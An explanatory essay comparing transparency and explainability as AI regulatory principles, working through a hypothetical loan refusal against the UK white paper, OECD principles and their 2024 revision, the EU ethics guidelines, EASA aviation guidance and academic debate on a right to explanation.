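# Transparency and Explainability as Separate Principles in AI Regulation

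## What do transparency and explainability mean as two regulatory principles?

Governments and international bodies commonly set transparency and explainability as principles for artificial intelligence. Both concern information about an AI system, but some official lists combine them and others separate them. The UK government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation combines them as "appropriate transparency and explainability", one of five principles for regulators to apply. Singapore lists them separately among its eleven principles, as Chen notes in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, the record of a 2024 meeting there of officials, companies and academics.

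In one common reading, transparency and explainability are different duties. Transparency means sharing facts that someone already holds about an AI system and its use, at or before the time of a decision. Explainability means being able to give an understandable account of how the system reached a particular output, usually afterwards. These working definitions apply below unless a source's own usage is being discussed.

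The UK government's definitions are close to the working definitions used here. It defines transparency as "the communication of appropriate information about an AI system to relevant people", for example how, when and for what purposes an organisation uses it. It defines explainability as the extent to which those people can "access, interpret and understand" the system's decision-making. However, neither definition mentions timing, and the second covers decision-making in general, while the working definition of explainability covers one output at a time.

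*Article 3* of the European Union's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model is the component that has learned from data how to turn input into output. Under *Recital 97* of the Act, a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A feature is one item of input data that a model uses, such as income. Google calls it an input variable in its teaching material for developers.

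The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work, such as a bank or an employer. An affected person is someone the deployer makes a decision about with the system's help. The Act refers to "affected persons", but none of the 68 definitions in Article 3 covers the term.

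### Ana's loan

Ana applies for a loan. The lender, which is the deployer here, runs a model on three features: her income of 32,000 euros, one recorded missed payment, and debts equal to 40% of her income. The model outputs a refusal, and the lender turns her down.

She could receive two quite different pieces of information about this.

| | Notice, when she applies | Explanation, after the refusal |
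|---|---|---|
| Content | The lender uses AI to assess applications; which data the model takes in; its known error rates; whom to contact | Why the lender refused her: which of her three figures counted against her, and how much |
| Who gets the same text | Every applicant | Ana |
| What the lender does to write it | Looks up facts in its own files, or asks the provider | Works out how the model got from her figures to a refusal |

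In the United States, the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, publishes a sample form for explaining a refusal, on which the lender ticks its principal reasons. Three of the boxes fit Ana: insufficient income for the amount requested, excessive obligations in relation to income, and delinquent credit. This is a problem because the lender could plausibly tick any of them, though only some may have contributed to the refusal.

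### Disclosing facts and producing an account

The lender has all the information in the notice before Ana applies. It knows that it uses a model and which data the model uses, so it can meet a duty to disclose those facts by looking them up and passing them on.

The lender has Ana's three figures and the refusal, but neither is a reason for the decision. Perhaps the missed payment would have ruled out any application, or perhaps it made no difference and her debts alone were too high. To find out, someone has to reconstruct how the model got from the figures to the refusal, and quite possibly nobody has done so. A duty to explain can therefore require the lender to produce an explanation that doesn't yet exist.

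How much work this takes depends on the model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, describes two extremes. A decision tree is a chain of if-then rules, and anyone can follow Ana's figures down the branches to the refusal, so explaining it takes almost no extra work. A deep neural network passes the figures through layers of calculations involving thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers, which interact in such complex ways that nobody can conclusively attribute the output to particular combinations of inputs. Some techniques estimate an attribution afterwards, but how far anyone can trust them is a large and separate question.

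Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, put a prior question. Before anyone extracts an explanation from a system or words it for the reader, does the system contain the information that would settle the matter at all? If it does not, an explanation technique will still return something, and the result will be an approximation at best and misleading at worst. A lender acting in good faith could thus look hard for Ana's reasons and come back with nothing true to tell her. (Their own word for the whole relation between people's questions and a system's capacity to answer them is "transparency", which is wider than the working sense.)

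The same paper, which uses a municipality's recruitment tool as its test case, adds that "why was the candidate rejected?" is a question about a process, not an algorithm. Ana's question is also about a process. If the lender chose the cut-off score, or a loan officer reviewed the file and agreed with the model, then even a perfect explanation of the model leaves out part of why she didn't get the loan.

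Disclosure also has difficulties, but they are the more ordinary ones of measuring facts and getting them from other companies. A lender required to disclose its model's known error rate has nothing to report if no one has measured it, and the lender may not have to test the model unless another rule requires it. The provider may also hold facts that the lender lacks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a British survey of financial firms in which half the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they use, because it came from third parties. Once the lender has the error rate, it can give the same figure to every applicant, whereas it must explain each refusal separately.

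### Each without the other

Suppose the lender publishes everything it has on the model, including its purpose, training data, test results and code. Ana could read all of it and still not know why the lender turned her down. Chen reports the view at the Singapore meeting that open-source release often gives only an "illusion of transparency", since most people cannot find a decision in thousands of lines of source code. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that even a firm's supervisors may not fully understand a model after the firm has documented how it works, and they cite research suggesting that people can keep track of only about seven rules at once.

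Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) gives a small example of full disclosure without explanation. Lawyers at the American firm used ChatGPT-4o to make the post's cover art. They could disclose the date, the twenty minutes of work, the first prompt, every later version and their reasons for choosing that model, but they could not explain the font or the colour scheme. They readily acknowledge that the font is unimportant. The post classes the prompts and drafts as "process explainability" and the facts about the model as "design explainability", but both are transparency under the working definition.

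The same post also describes the reverse case. A mortgage applicant gets a letter giving the reasons for refusal: a low credit score, a high debt-to-income ratio, and insufficient collateral. The letter might add that two delinquent accounts and heavy use of existing credit lowered the score. This is a good explanation, and the applicant can check every item. But according to Debevoise, an algorithmic model probably scored the application before a human underwriter looked at it, and the reasons in the letter don't reveal this.

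If Ana got such a letter, she would know what had counted against her but not that a model was involved. She could not ask how often the model errs or ask for a person to review what it did. If she disliked the use of a model, she would not have known to go to another lender.

### Why regulators want each

The case for transparency is that it allows informed choice and oversight. Both are prominent in *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles that the FDA agreed with its Canadian and British counterparts. With good information about a device, a clinician can weigh its risks and benefits and see whether it is meant to inform a doctor's judgement or replace it. The people responsible for the device can also notice when its performance declines. The UK government holds that regulators need enough information about AI systems to apply its other principles,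 for instance to identify who is accountable when something goes wrong. Its later advice to regulators, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), adds that people need to know which routes to redress are open to them, which a lender, for example, can print on a form in advance.

Explainability serves people who have received a decision and want to understand or contest it. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* suggests that an explanation include the main factors in the decision, or the reason a similar-looking case had a different outcome, so that individuals can "understand and challenge the outcome". *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, likewise treats explanations as the source of the information people need to contest a decision.

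Explanations help other people too. Chen describes an applicant, Alice, whom a bank's AI system rejects without giving reasons, so she cannot improve her chances next time. Worse, if the rejection came from a bias in the system's training data, the bias may go unnoticed and harm later applicants. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report a further concern among financial supervisors, that people cannot critically assess results they do not understand. An insurer, for example, might underprice its risks for some time before anyone noticed.

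It is less clear how much explanation is enough. The UK government conceded that it is not always possible to explain an AI system's logic intelligibly, that in many settings this poses no substantial risk, and that a human decision may be no easier to explain. Debevoise bases an argument on that last point. A loan officer could not list every consideration behind a refusal with its exact weight, and American credit law requires only the specific reasons, which Debevoise takes to mean the most important factors.

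The comparison is a fair excuse for an incomplete explanation, but a much weaker one for a false explanation. The same lawyers warn that when someone asks a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) why it produced an output, it will generate an answer that is almost certainly inaccurate. Ana can do without the exact weights, but ticking the wrong box would leave her worse off than ticking none, because she may spend a year fixing something that never mattered.

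### The same word for both

Many texts use "transparency" for all of this. In *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act, part of the law's preamble, the word covers traceability and explainability, making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, and informing affected persons about their rights. The FDA and its partners likewise treat explainability as an aspect of transparency and include a device's logic among the things to communicate "when available". Under either usage, Ana's notice and her explanation both count as transparency, so she cannot tell from the word alone which of them a lender owes her.

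Professional definitions of transparency can contradict each other. Debevoise defines it as telling people when they are dealing with an AI tool or AI-generated content, so that they do not mistake it for a human or a human's work. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), a paper proposing standards for fairness in machine learning, defines it as how accessible and understandable a system's internal mechanisms and decision processes are to people without technical training, and treats explainability as one of transparency's two critical components.

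Ana's lender would meet the law firm's definition of transparency by stating in one line on the application form that AI will assess the application. Under the other definition, the lender could add the data sources and error rates and still fall short until a layperson could follow how the model makes decisions. The working sense lies between the two because it includes the data and error rates but leaves the reasons for Ana's refusal to explainability.

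The meaning of "interpretability" also varies. In the working sense, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues share, it is how far a person can follow a model's workings directly. Debevoise uses it for how understandable and helpful an output is to its intended user, which someone could judge without knowing anything about the model's workings. Specialists confuse these terms too. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) included a chart of the three terms and credited it to the researcher Zachary Lipton. A footnote added after publication acknowledges that this misreported Lipton, who uses "interpretability" as the umbrella term for transparency and after-the-fact explanation.

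## Is the difference a matter of before and after the decision?

The working definitions place disclosure at or before the decision and explanation usually after it. Ana's notice and refusal letter fit this pattern, but they are only one example. If timing separated the two duties, nobody could explain a decision in advance, and nothing people learn afterwards would count as disclosure.

### A grid with an empty cell

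*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) offers an influential classification of explanations by subject and timing. An explanation can describe how a system works in general or give the reasons for one specific decision, and it can be given before or after that decision. The paper then argues that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people no right to an explanation of a particular automated decision.

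Their example is a credit-scoring system, so Ana's case fits their grid:

| | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works in general | The types of data it considers, its purpose, and how a score can affect the terms of a loan | The same information |
| Why one decision came out as it did | Empty | Ana's score, the data that counted in her case, and the weight of each item |

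They left one cell empty because, they reasoned, nobody can know the rationale for a specific decision before it is made, so an advance explanation can only be about the system. They used this point to argue that a company's legal duty to inform people about automated decisions cannot cover the reasons for a specific one, because the duty applies when the company collects their data, before any decision. They call this the "timeline problem".

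Even if the cell is empty, timing doesn't separate disclosure from explanation. An empty cell would show at most that reasons for a specific decision have to come after it. But the lender can describe its system in general either before or after it refuses Ana, so information that comes after a decision isn't necessarily a reason for it.

Wachter and colleagues themselves conceded that when a company uses a simple or linear model and fully discloses it, people can in principle predict the rationale of a specific decision beforehand. They mentioned this in only one sentence, but their critics built a general argument on much the same point.

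### Working out the answer in advance

Selbst and Powles replied later in 2017, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, that a trained machine-learning model is generally deterministic, so the same inputs give the same output unless the model changes. The rules and weights that decide Ana's application also decide everyone else's, so anyone with a complete account of the system and her three figures can work out her result. They conclude that as soon as someone can explain the system, they can also explain specific decisions.

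Suppose Ana's lender uses a scorecard, a model simple enough to print on one sheet. Every applicant starts with 50 points. The lender adds one point for each 1,000 euros of income, takes off ten for each missed payment, and takes off one for each percentage point of debt relative to income. It lends to anyone who reaches 40. Ana's total is

50 + 32 − 10 − 40 = 32,

so she falls eight points short. Without the missed payment she would have scored 42 and got the loan. If the lender publishes the sheet, she can do this sum a week before she applies, and a refusal letter could tell her nothing more about the model's reasons.

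Real credit scores have worked in a similar way. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the American scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted features, and gave interpretability as a reason. The features included the debt ratio and the number of late payments. FICO and its competitor Experian also offered guides for improving one's score, which are useful only if people can know in advance what counts.

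Ana's sum and the refusal letter would contain the same figures, weights and pass mark, and would differ only in tense. A defender of the grid could object that the sum is only a prediction, because nobody can explain an event that hasn't happened. That is true, but it only affects what we call the sum.

The phrase "before the decision" is also unclear. Selbst and Powles observe that a company can find the reasons for a result before it issues any decision, by running the person's data through the model. Say the model scores Ana on Monday and a loan officer signs the refusal on Thursday. Reasons for the score that reach the officer on Tuesday come after the output but before the decision, so they meet the timing part of both working definitions.

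The reply also has weak points. An engineer with every number in a deep neural network could compute Ana's refusal perfectly and still have no idea what to tell her. Selbst and Powles accept that many systems, and the decisions they produce, are hard to explain. They claim only that someone who can explain the system can also explain the decision.

Even that conditional claim depends on what counts as explaining the system. Selbst and Powles consider a test that measures how important each feature is on average. A typical applicant would learn a good deal from the result, but an unusual applicant would learn nothing. They answer that the law promises *meaningful* information to each individual, and that information is meaningful only if she can do something with it, such as contest the decision. A result from which she learns nothing about her own case does not meet that standard. This is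 a reasonable way to read a legal right, but it also means accepting that a general account can be accurate, and useful to most people, without explaining a particular decision.

Selbst and Powles allow one kind of system that someone could explain in general but not case by case, a system with randomised output. They argue that nothing specific remains to explain in each case, because the outcome depends on chance. In 2017 they knew of no machine-learning models that worked this way, though they thought a use for one might develop. Large language models now usually work this way, picking each next word partly at random, so the same application could get different answers on different days.

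These systems' decisions can still be partly explained, however. If a model refuses applicants with Ana's figures 95 times in 100, her refusal is due much more to her figures than to chance. She could learn the odds and the reasons for them from an explanation given in advance, but she could learn the outcome of her own case only from a record made at the time.

Wachter and colleagues leave one cell empty in their table, the one for explaining a specific decision before it is made. Such an explanation is possible for a published scorecard, partly possible for a model with some randomness, and perhaps impossible in practice for a deterministic network that nobody understands. In that last case, the difficulty is the model's complexity, which is still there after the decision.

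### Explanations in flight and records after a crash

A pilot may need an explanation while there is still time to act on it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allows for this in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The paper defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information "with appropriate timing" on how an application produces its results. The designer therefore has to choose the timing for each task.

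EASA separates two types of explainability by their audience. Operational explainability is for people who work with the system, such as flight crew and air traffic controllers. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers who build the system, authorities that certify it, staff who maintain it and investigators who examine what it did. EASA groups engineers with investigators because both want very detailed information about the system's inner workings, whereas a pilot wants an explanation that suits the operation. The grouping does not follow timing, since the engineers finish before the first flight and the investigators arrive after an accident.

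One of EASA's examples is an assistant that proposes where to divert a flight. Its explanation to the crew might include the goal of the proposal and the weight of each factor. It might also include the source of the weather data, because two pilots relying on different sources could misunderstand each other. The explanation has to be brief when time is short. The crew receives it after the system has produced its proposal and before the pilot accepts or rejects it. Ana's loan officer is in the same position on Tuesday, but with much more time to think.

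Other explanations come earlier or later. EASA wants the crew to know before a system lowers the undercarriage, because the wheels affect the aircraft's performance and a surprise could startle the crew. If this message gives no reason, it is notice under the working definition, though EASA includes it under explainability. In a time-critical situation, the crew may have no use for an explanation until afterward.

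Some explanation even happens during training. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for knowledge that pilots gain in training and later use to work out why the system acted as it did. Ana does much the same when she learns the scorecard and then applies it to her own figures.

The 2024 paper is guidance for companies seeking approval, and is still changing. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue, open for comment until 12 August 2026, that would extend the guidance to advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. The 2024 paper already anticipates that a fully autonomous flight would need no operational explainability because it would have no end user. Investigators would presumably still want explainability for their own work.

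Accident investigators also receive disclosure after the event. EASA wants systems to record enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. If the system is on board, the data should be stored in a crashworthy memory that keeps it for long periods without power. Investigators who recover the data get existing facts about what went into the system and what came out, but they still have to work out why it produced those outputs. If timing alone separated explanation from disclosure, handing over this log would count as explanation, even though it is disclosure in every other respect.

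### Other places to draw the line

Timing is only one way to classify information about AI. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, coded the Act's requirements by who is addressed, what is explained, and when. (They call all of these explanation duties, including the provider's technical documentation and instructions for use, so they use "explanation" more broadly than the working definition does.) Who is addressed or what is explained might separate disclosure from explanation better than timing does. So might whether the information already exists when someone asks for it.

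#### What the information describes

The British data regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published guidance in 2020 that relies on this criterion. Slaughter and May's *Explaining AI* (2020) summarises the guidance as listing six types of explanation, each with a process-based and an outcome-based version. Process-based explanations demonstrate good governance in the design and use of a system, while outcome-based explanations clarify the result of a specific decision. Neither label depends on when anyone provides the information.

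The guidance also uses "explanation" for things that Ana's lender could look up. One type covers whom to contact for a human review, and another covers which data the organisation used in a particular decision. The second type is awkward for this criterion because Ana's income is specific to her decision but is a fact on file, not a reason.

#### Who receives it

EASA's two audiences show that what a good explanation contains depends a lot on the reader. Brännström and colleagues go further and make transparency itself depend on the reader. They define it as a system's capacity to answer people's questions, and the questions that count come from each role's rights, obligations and practical responsibilities. A job candidate asks why she was rejected, a recruiter asks how the tool produced the scores, and an auditor asks whether all candidates get equal treatment. A system can be transparent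 to one of them and opaque to another, for instance when the provider has information that the deployer's staff cannot access.

Explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator to have the information it needs. A regulator who wants to be sure that a lender's model never takes in an applicant's religion may need only a verified list of inputs, even if nobody can explain the model's individual predictions. A lender that can explain every refusal may share none of those explanations with the regulator, or may share thousands that don't settle whether the model treats two groups alike.

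All this helps in deciding what to tell someone, but it helps much less in separating disclosure from explanation, because the same person often needs both. Brännström and colleagues come closer by distinguishing between questions that can be answered from the structure of a decision process and questions that need information about a particular run of it. But this distinction concerns what the answer describes, regardless of who asks. They also deliberately set aside whether the recipient can understand the answer, and an explanation in the working sense has to be understandable.

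#### Whether it already exists

Lipton contrasts transparency, which answers "how does the model work?", with post-hoc explanation, which answers "what else can the model tell me?". By transparency he means understanding a model's mechanism, which is closer to interpretability in the working sense than to disclosure. He tests for it at three levels. For the whole model, a person should be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. For its parts, each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive meaning. For training, people should understand the learning algorithm well enough to prove, for example, that it will reach a unique solution. Ana's scorecard easily passes the first two tests.

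Post-hoc explanation extracts useful information from a trained model, often without showing how the model works. For example, a diagnostic model might point to similar past cases. In Lipton's account, "post-hoc" means after training, not after the decision, so an engineer could produce such an explanation before the model had scored any real applicants. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) restates the contrast as one between how a model functions and "how it behaved, and why", and the past tense makes it look like a matter of timing.

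Lipton's contrast is between reasons that can be read directly and reasons that someone has to extract. He warns that the division is not absolute, and that the type of model doesn't determine whether its reasons are readable. A deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Ana could not follow a scorecard with 600 features any better than she could a black box.

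Whether information already exists matters a great deal to whoever has to comply, but it is an unstable way to define the difference between disclosure and explanation. Once the lender has written Ana's refusal letter, the explanation exists, so sending a copy a year later would count as disclosure. And if the lender had carelessly never measured its error rate, that figure would be grouped with explanations because it would still have to be produced.

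### Eight documents on four criteria

The last column of the table below shows whether a reader can learn from each document why the system produced one particular output, which is the working definition of an explanation. A good criterion should give the same answers as that column.

| Document | When it arrives | What it describes | Who receives it | Does the information already exist? | Reasons for one output? |
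|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notice | Before or at first use | The system | Ana, or any other customer | Yes | No |
| Instructions for use | Before | The system | Deployer | Yes | No |
| Technical documentation of the model | Before | The system | Regulators | Yes | No |
| Study of each feature's average importance | Before or after | The system | Deployer or auditor | No, someone has to run the tests | No |
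| Published scorecard, worked through with Ana's figures | Before | One output | Ana | No, but the sum takes a minute | Yes |
| Reasons for a proposed diversion | During use, before the pilot decides | One output | Pilot | No, the system generates them | Yes |
| Log of inputs and outputs | After | Individual outputs | Investigators | Yes | No |
| Refusal letter with reasons | After | One output | Ana | Usually not | Yes |

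Timing is a poor way to separate transparency from explainability. It would count the log as an explanation but not the worked scorecard or the pilot's reasons, and it can't classify the study of average importance. Sorting by recipient works no better, since Ana gets both the chatbot notice and the refusal letter.

The other two criteria each misclassify one item as an explanation. Sorting by whether the information exists misclassifies the study of average importance, and sorting by what the document describes misclassifies the log. These are errors because neither the study nor the log gives the reasons for any single output.

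The better of the two criteria is what the document describes. Admittedly, the definition of an explanation already favors this criterion by mentioning a particular output. But the classification also doesn't depend on when someone asks for the document or how carefully the lender has kept its files. The criterion's one mistake is easy to correct by checking whether a document about a single output gives the reasons for it or only records what happened.

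## How do the OECD principles and the EU ethics guidelines relate the two?

Two sets of guidance from the spring of 2019 influenced many of the AI rules that followed. In April, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In May, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Neither text is legally binding, but 46 countries had adhered to the Recommendation by the end of 2023, according to the OECD (2024), and the EU AI Act's recital on transparency is based on the guidelines.

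The OECD joins transparency and explainability in the title of a single principle. The expert group makes explainability one part of transparency.

### One principle, four purposes

The OECD's Principle 1.3 is titled "Transparency and explainability", but the word "explainability" never appears in the text below the title. Under the principle, everyone who plays an active role in developing or running an AI system should commit to "transparency and responsible disclosure" and provide meaningful information for four purposes. The table compares the original wording with that of the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and uses the working definitions to classify each purpose.

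| Purpose | 2019 | 2024 | Working sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Of "AI systems" | Adds "including their capabilities and limitations" | Transparency |
| Awareness | That people are interacting with AI, including at work | Unchanged | Transparency |
| Understanding a result | For anyone affected; no particular information named | "Where feasible and useful", plain information on data sources, "factors, processes and/or logic" | Explainability, except for the data sources |
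| Challenging a result | For anyone adversely affected, based on plain information about the factors and the logic | For the same people; no particular information named | Explainability in 2019, either in 2024 |

Ana's lender can meet the aims of general understanding and awareness with facts from its files, such as the model's error rate and the fact that it uses a model. To help her understand the refusal, it must give reasons. The one exception is the source of the data, which is a fact the lender can look up. Knowing that her income figure came from a payslip doesn't explain why 32,000 euros was too little.

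The 2024 wording on challenging a result could cover many kinds of information. To challenge the refusal, Ana might need the reasons for it, a copy of her data, or only the address of the complaints department.

### What the revision changed

The OECD wanted the revision to clarify what information people should get. The 2019 text did not specify what information they should get to understand a result. Under the revised text, everyone affected should now get plain information on the factors and logic behind the result, so an applicant who got a loan on poor terms can ask for it too.

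But the clause on challenging a result used to include the same information, and that clause is now vaguer. The new condition, "where feasible and useful", also applies to the factors and logic. Suppose the lender uses a neural network that nobody can explain. It could tell Ana that giving reasons isn't feasible, and give her the three figures on file and a complaint form. She could correct a wrong income figure, but she would have no way to argue that the model had treated the right figures badly. The lender might also decide that reasons wouldn't be useful, and the OECD doesn't specify who judges this.

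This loss may be smaller than it looks. The 2019 text already limited all four kinds of information to what was appropriate to the context and "consistent with the state of art", so the lender with the neural network had an excuse under that version too. The clause on challenges also has no feasibility condition of its own. If Ana can't challenge the refusal without reasons, the information that enables her to challenge it must include them. The OECD's published rationale supports this reading, since it still lists the factors and logic among what helps people contest an outcome, though only "to the extent practicable".

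The OECD also made a smaller change, from "and" to "and/or". In 2019 it asked for both the factors and the logic, and now either is enough. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou et al., 2022) argues that the reasons for an algorithm's output must always include both the data and the procedure, just as the result of a vote depends on both the ballots and how the majority is computed. Under the new wording, the lender could name only its factors (income, missed payments and debts), which Ana already knew from the notice.

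The OECD also replaced "outcome" with "output" and added "content" to the list of things an AI system produces, which extends the list to generative AI. The change from "outcome" to "output" may only be tidying, but it could matter where a loan officer makes the final decision, because the output is then the model's score and the outcome Ana cares about is the refusal.

The 2024 revision of the OECD principles links plain information on factors and logic to understanding results, whereas the earlier text linked it to challenging them. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) reports this change the wrong way round.

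### How the OECD defines the two words

The OECD's rationale separates transparency from explainability much more clearly than the principle does. It concedes that transparency "carries multiple meanings", and the first it gives is disclosing that AI is in use, whether in a decision or in a conversation with a chatbot. Disclosure should be proportionate to the importance of the interaction, and a loan application is presumably important enough to warrant it. The OECD adds that as AI becomes ubiquitous, disclosure may be less desirable or feasible in some cases.

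Transparency also means enabling people to understand how developers build and train a system and how it operates in its field, so that consumers, for example, can make better choices. It does not generally extend to disclosing source code or proprietary datasets, which may be trade secrets and may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. This is close to the working sense of transparency, but the OECD also includes public debate about AI and new bodies to promote that debate.

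The OECD defines explainability as enabling people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it. This is nearly the same as the working definition, but it omits the reference to timing.

The OECD isn't consistent about this, however. In its 2024 report to its Council, the OECD describes AI transparency as telling users that they are dealing with AI, enabling them to interpret outputs, and "in some cases explaining the decision-making logic". Here explanation is part of transparency, as it is in the EU guidelines.

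#### What explanations cost

The drawbacks acknowledged in the rationale all concern explainability. For some systems, requiring an explanation may reduce accuracy, because the developer may have to reduce the variables to a number people can follow. It may also harm privacy or security, and it may add complexity and expense, which could put small firms at a disproportionate disadvantage.

The lender's decisions become less accurate only if it replaces its model with a simpler one. If it keeps the complex model and explains the outputs afterwards, its decisions remain as accurate as before, though the explanations may be wrong. Explaining Ana's refusal by comparing her with a successful applicant may also compromise that applicant's privacy by revealing something about their finances.

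#### What an explanation may contain

The OECD suggests several things that an explanation could contain, and leaves the choice to whoever gives it. With the 50-point scorecard, on which Ana scored 32 and needed 40, they would look like this:

- **The main factors.** Her debts took off 40 points and her missed payment took off 10.
- **The determinant factors.** The OECD doesn't define these. If they are the factors that tipped the result, the missed payment is one, because without it she would have scored 42. But her debts are another, since eight percentage points less would have brought her to exactly 40.
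- **The data, logic or algorithm behind the outcome.** This could be her three figures, or the scorecard itself.
- **Why a similar case came out differently.** Another applicant with the same income and debts, but no missed payment, got the loan.

All of these are true, but they would leave Ana with different impressions. She would conclude from the main factors that her debts were the problem, but from the comparison that the missed payment was. Her three figures alone would not explain the decision, although a lender could read the list as allowing them. The OECD also says that any explanation should allow people to understand and challenge the outcome, which would rule out giving only the figures.

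### Explicability, transparency and explainability in the EU guidelines

The expert group's guidelines begin with four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. They then set seven practical requirements, including transparency. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on research ethics and data protection, summarises the transparency requirement as having three parts: traceability, explainability, and communication.

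Explicability is much broader than explainability, despite the similar name. It calls for transparent processes, open communication about what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions that can be explained, as far as possible, to the people they affect. The transparency requirement puts most of this into practice, and explainability is one part of that requirement.

Most readers probably won't distinguish "explainability" from "explicability". Kirat and colleagues use the two interchangeably in their paper on European and French law. They found no general definition of explainability in European or French legislation, and they observe that most institutional documents use "explicability" instead.

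#### Traceability

Developers should document the datasets, how the data was gathered and labelled, the algorithms, and the system's decisions to the best possible standard. Someone can then use these records to find out why a decision was wrong and perhaps prevent the next mistake. Ana's lender, for example, would keep a log of her figures and her score. Traceability is mostly about keeping records, and it becomes transparency in the working sense only when the lender shows those records to someone.

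#### Explainability

This part covers both the system's technical processes and the human decisions around it. When a system significantly affects people's lives, they should be able to demand a suitable explanation of how it makes decisions. The explanation should be timely and suit the recipient's expertise, whether the recipient is a layperson, a regulator or a researcher.

Under the guidelines, an organisation should also explain why it uses the system, how the system's designers made their choices, and how far the system influences the organisation's decisions. These explanations can be very useful to Ana, because the lender's policy may have contributed as much to her refusal as its model did. But the lender's purpose in using AI is the same for every applicant and the lender already knows it, so stating that purpose is transparency in the working sense.

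#### Communication

Transparency in the working sense includes people's right to know that they are interacting with an AI system, which should not pose as a human. It also means that the organisation should communicate the system's capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy, in a way that suits the audience.

Under this heading, people should also have the option of dealing with a human instead where fundamental rights require it. This option isn't itself information, but notice is much more valuable to Ana if she can act on it this way.

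#### When nobody can explain the output

The EU guidelines state that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such cases they propose other measures, such as traceability, auditing, and open communication about the system's capabilities. A system needs more explicability when its errors would do more harm, so one that assesses whether to release a prisoner needs more than one that recommends products to shoppers.

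Under the OECD's 2024 wording, the duty to explain the factors and logic behind an output lapses when it isn't feasible, and the clause requires nothing in its place. The EU expert group's approach, which does provide a substitute, is better for society because an auditor with good records may find that the lender's model is systematically unfair. It does less for Ana, who would receive general facts about the model instead of the reasons she asked for.

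### Ana's papers under both texts

The lender's file on Ana's loan might contain the following documents. The OECD column uses the 2024 text and the OECD's rationale.

| Document | OECD | EU guidelines | Working sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line on the form stating that AI assesses applications | Transparency | Communication, within transparency | Transparency |
| Sheet of error rates and known limits | Transparency | Communication, within transparency | Transparency |
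| Memo on why the lender uses the model | Transparency | Explainability, within transparency | Transparency |
| Record of the training data and its labelling | Traceability, within accountability | Traceability, within transparency | Transparency, if shared |
| Log of Ana's figures and score | Traceability, within accountability | Traceability, within transparency | Transparency, if shared |
| Refusal letter with reasons | Explainability | Explainability, within transparency | Explainability |

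Under the EU guidelines, everything in the file counts as transparency, including the refusal letter. A lender that promised Ana "transparency" in this sense would have to give her reasons. If it meant the word as the OECD's rationale uses it, it might have to give her only the line on the form, the sheet and the memo.

The memo falls under explainability in the EU guidelines because the expert group thinks the human decisions around a model should be explained too. The OECD principles would put it under transparency, which includes how an organisation deploys a system.

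The OECD itself has changed where it places the training record and the log. In 2019 it put traceability under "robustness, security and safety". In the revision it moved traceability to accountability, having concluded that it applies to all of the principles and to every phase of a system's life. The lender's duty to keep a log is much the same in all three places, but the placement affects whether a safety engineer, an auditor or someone like Ana would think to ask for it.

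### From the principle to national rules

In a questionnaire for the OECD's 2024 report, some governments said their main difficulty with the OECD principles was turning general values into practical measures. The OECD sorts national initiatives under Principle 1.3 into three groups: those that disclose that AI is in use, those that tell people how it works, and those that give people the factors behind decisions so that they can seek redress. For example, Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of the algorithms they use, and Norwegian law requires public bodies to explain decisions about individuals. The OECD also lists a "right to explanation" in the GDPR, but does not mention that Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that no such right exists.

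Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation, made a more systematic comparison. *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) covers 11 rulebooks from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States. Fritz and Giardini went through each rulebook paragraph by paragraph, labelled each provision with the kind of requirement it imposes, and matched each requirement to an OECD principle. The full report, *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), distinguishes 74 such requirements.

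The principle of transparency and explainability accounts for over 25% of the requirements outside the three largest economic powers, which emphasise it less. In the EU AI Act, over 40% of the requirements concern accountability.

These shares depend heavily on how requirements are sorted among the principles. When the OECD moved traceability and risk management to accountability in May 2024, Giardini and Fritz moved their risk-related requirements to match. Accountability's overall share rose by eight percentage points to 32%, and by 16 points in Canada and the United States, although no government had changed a rule.

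Giardini and Fischer (2024), in *AI Transparency and Explainability*, looked more closely at Principle 1.3 and described a "patchwork" of four main types of requirement:

- watermarks on AI-generated content
- disclosure that a system is in use
- disclosure of technical information
- rights to request information

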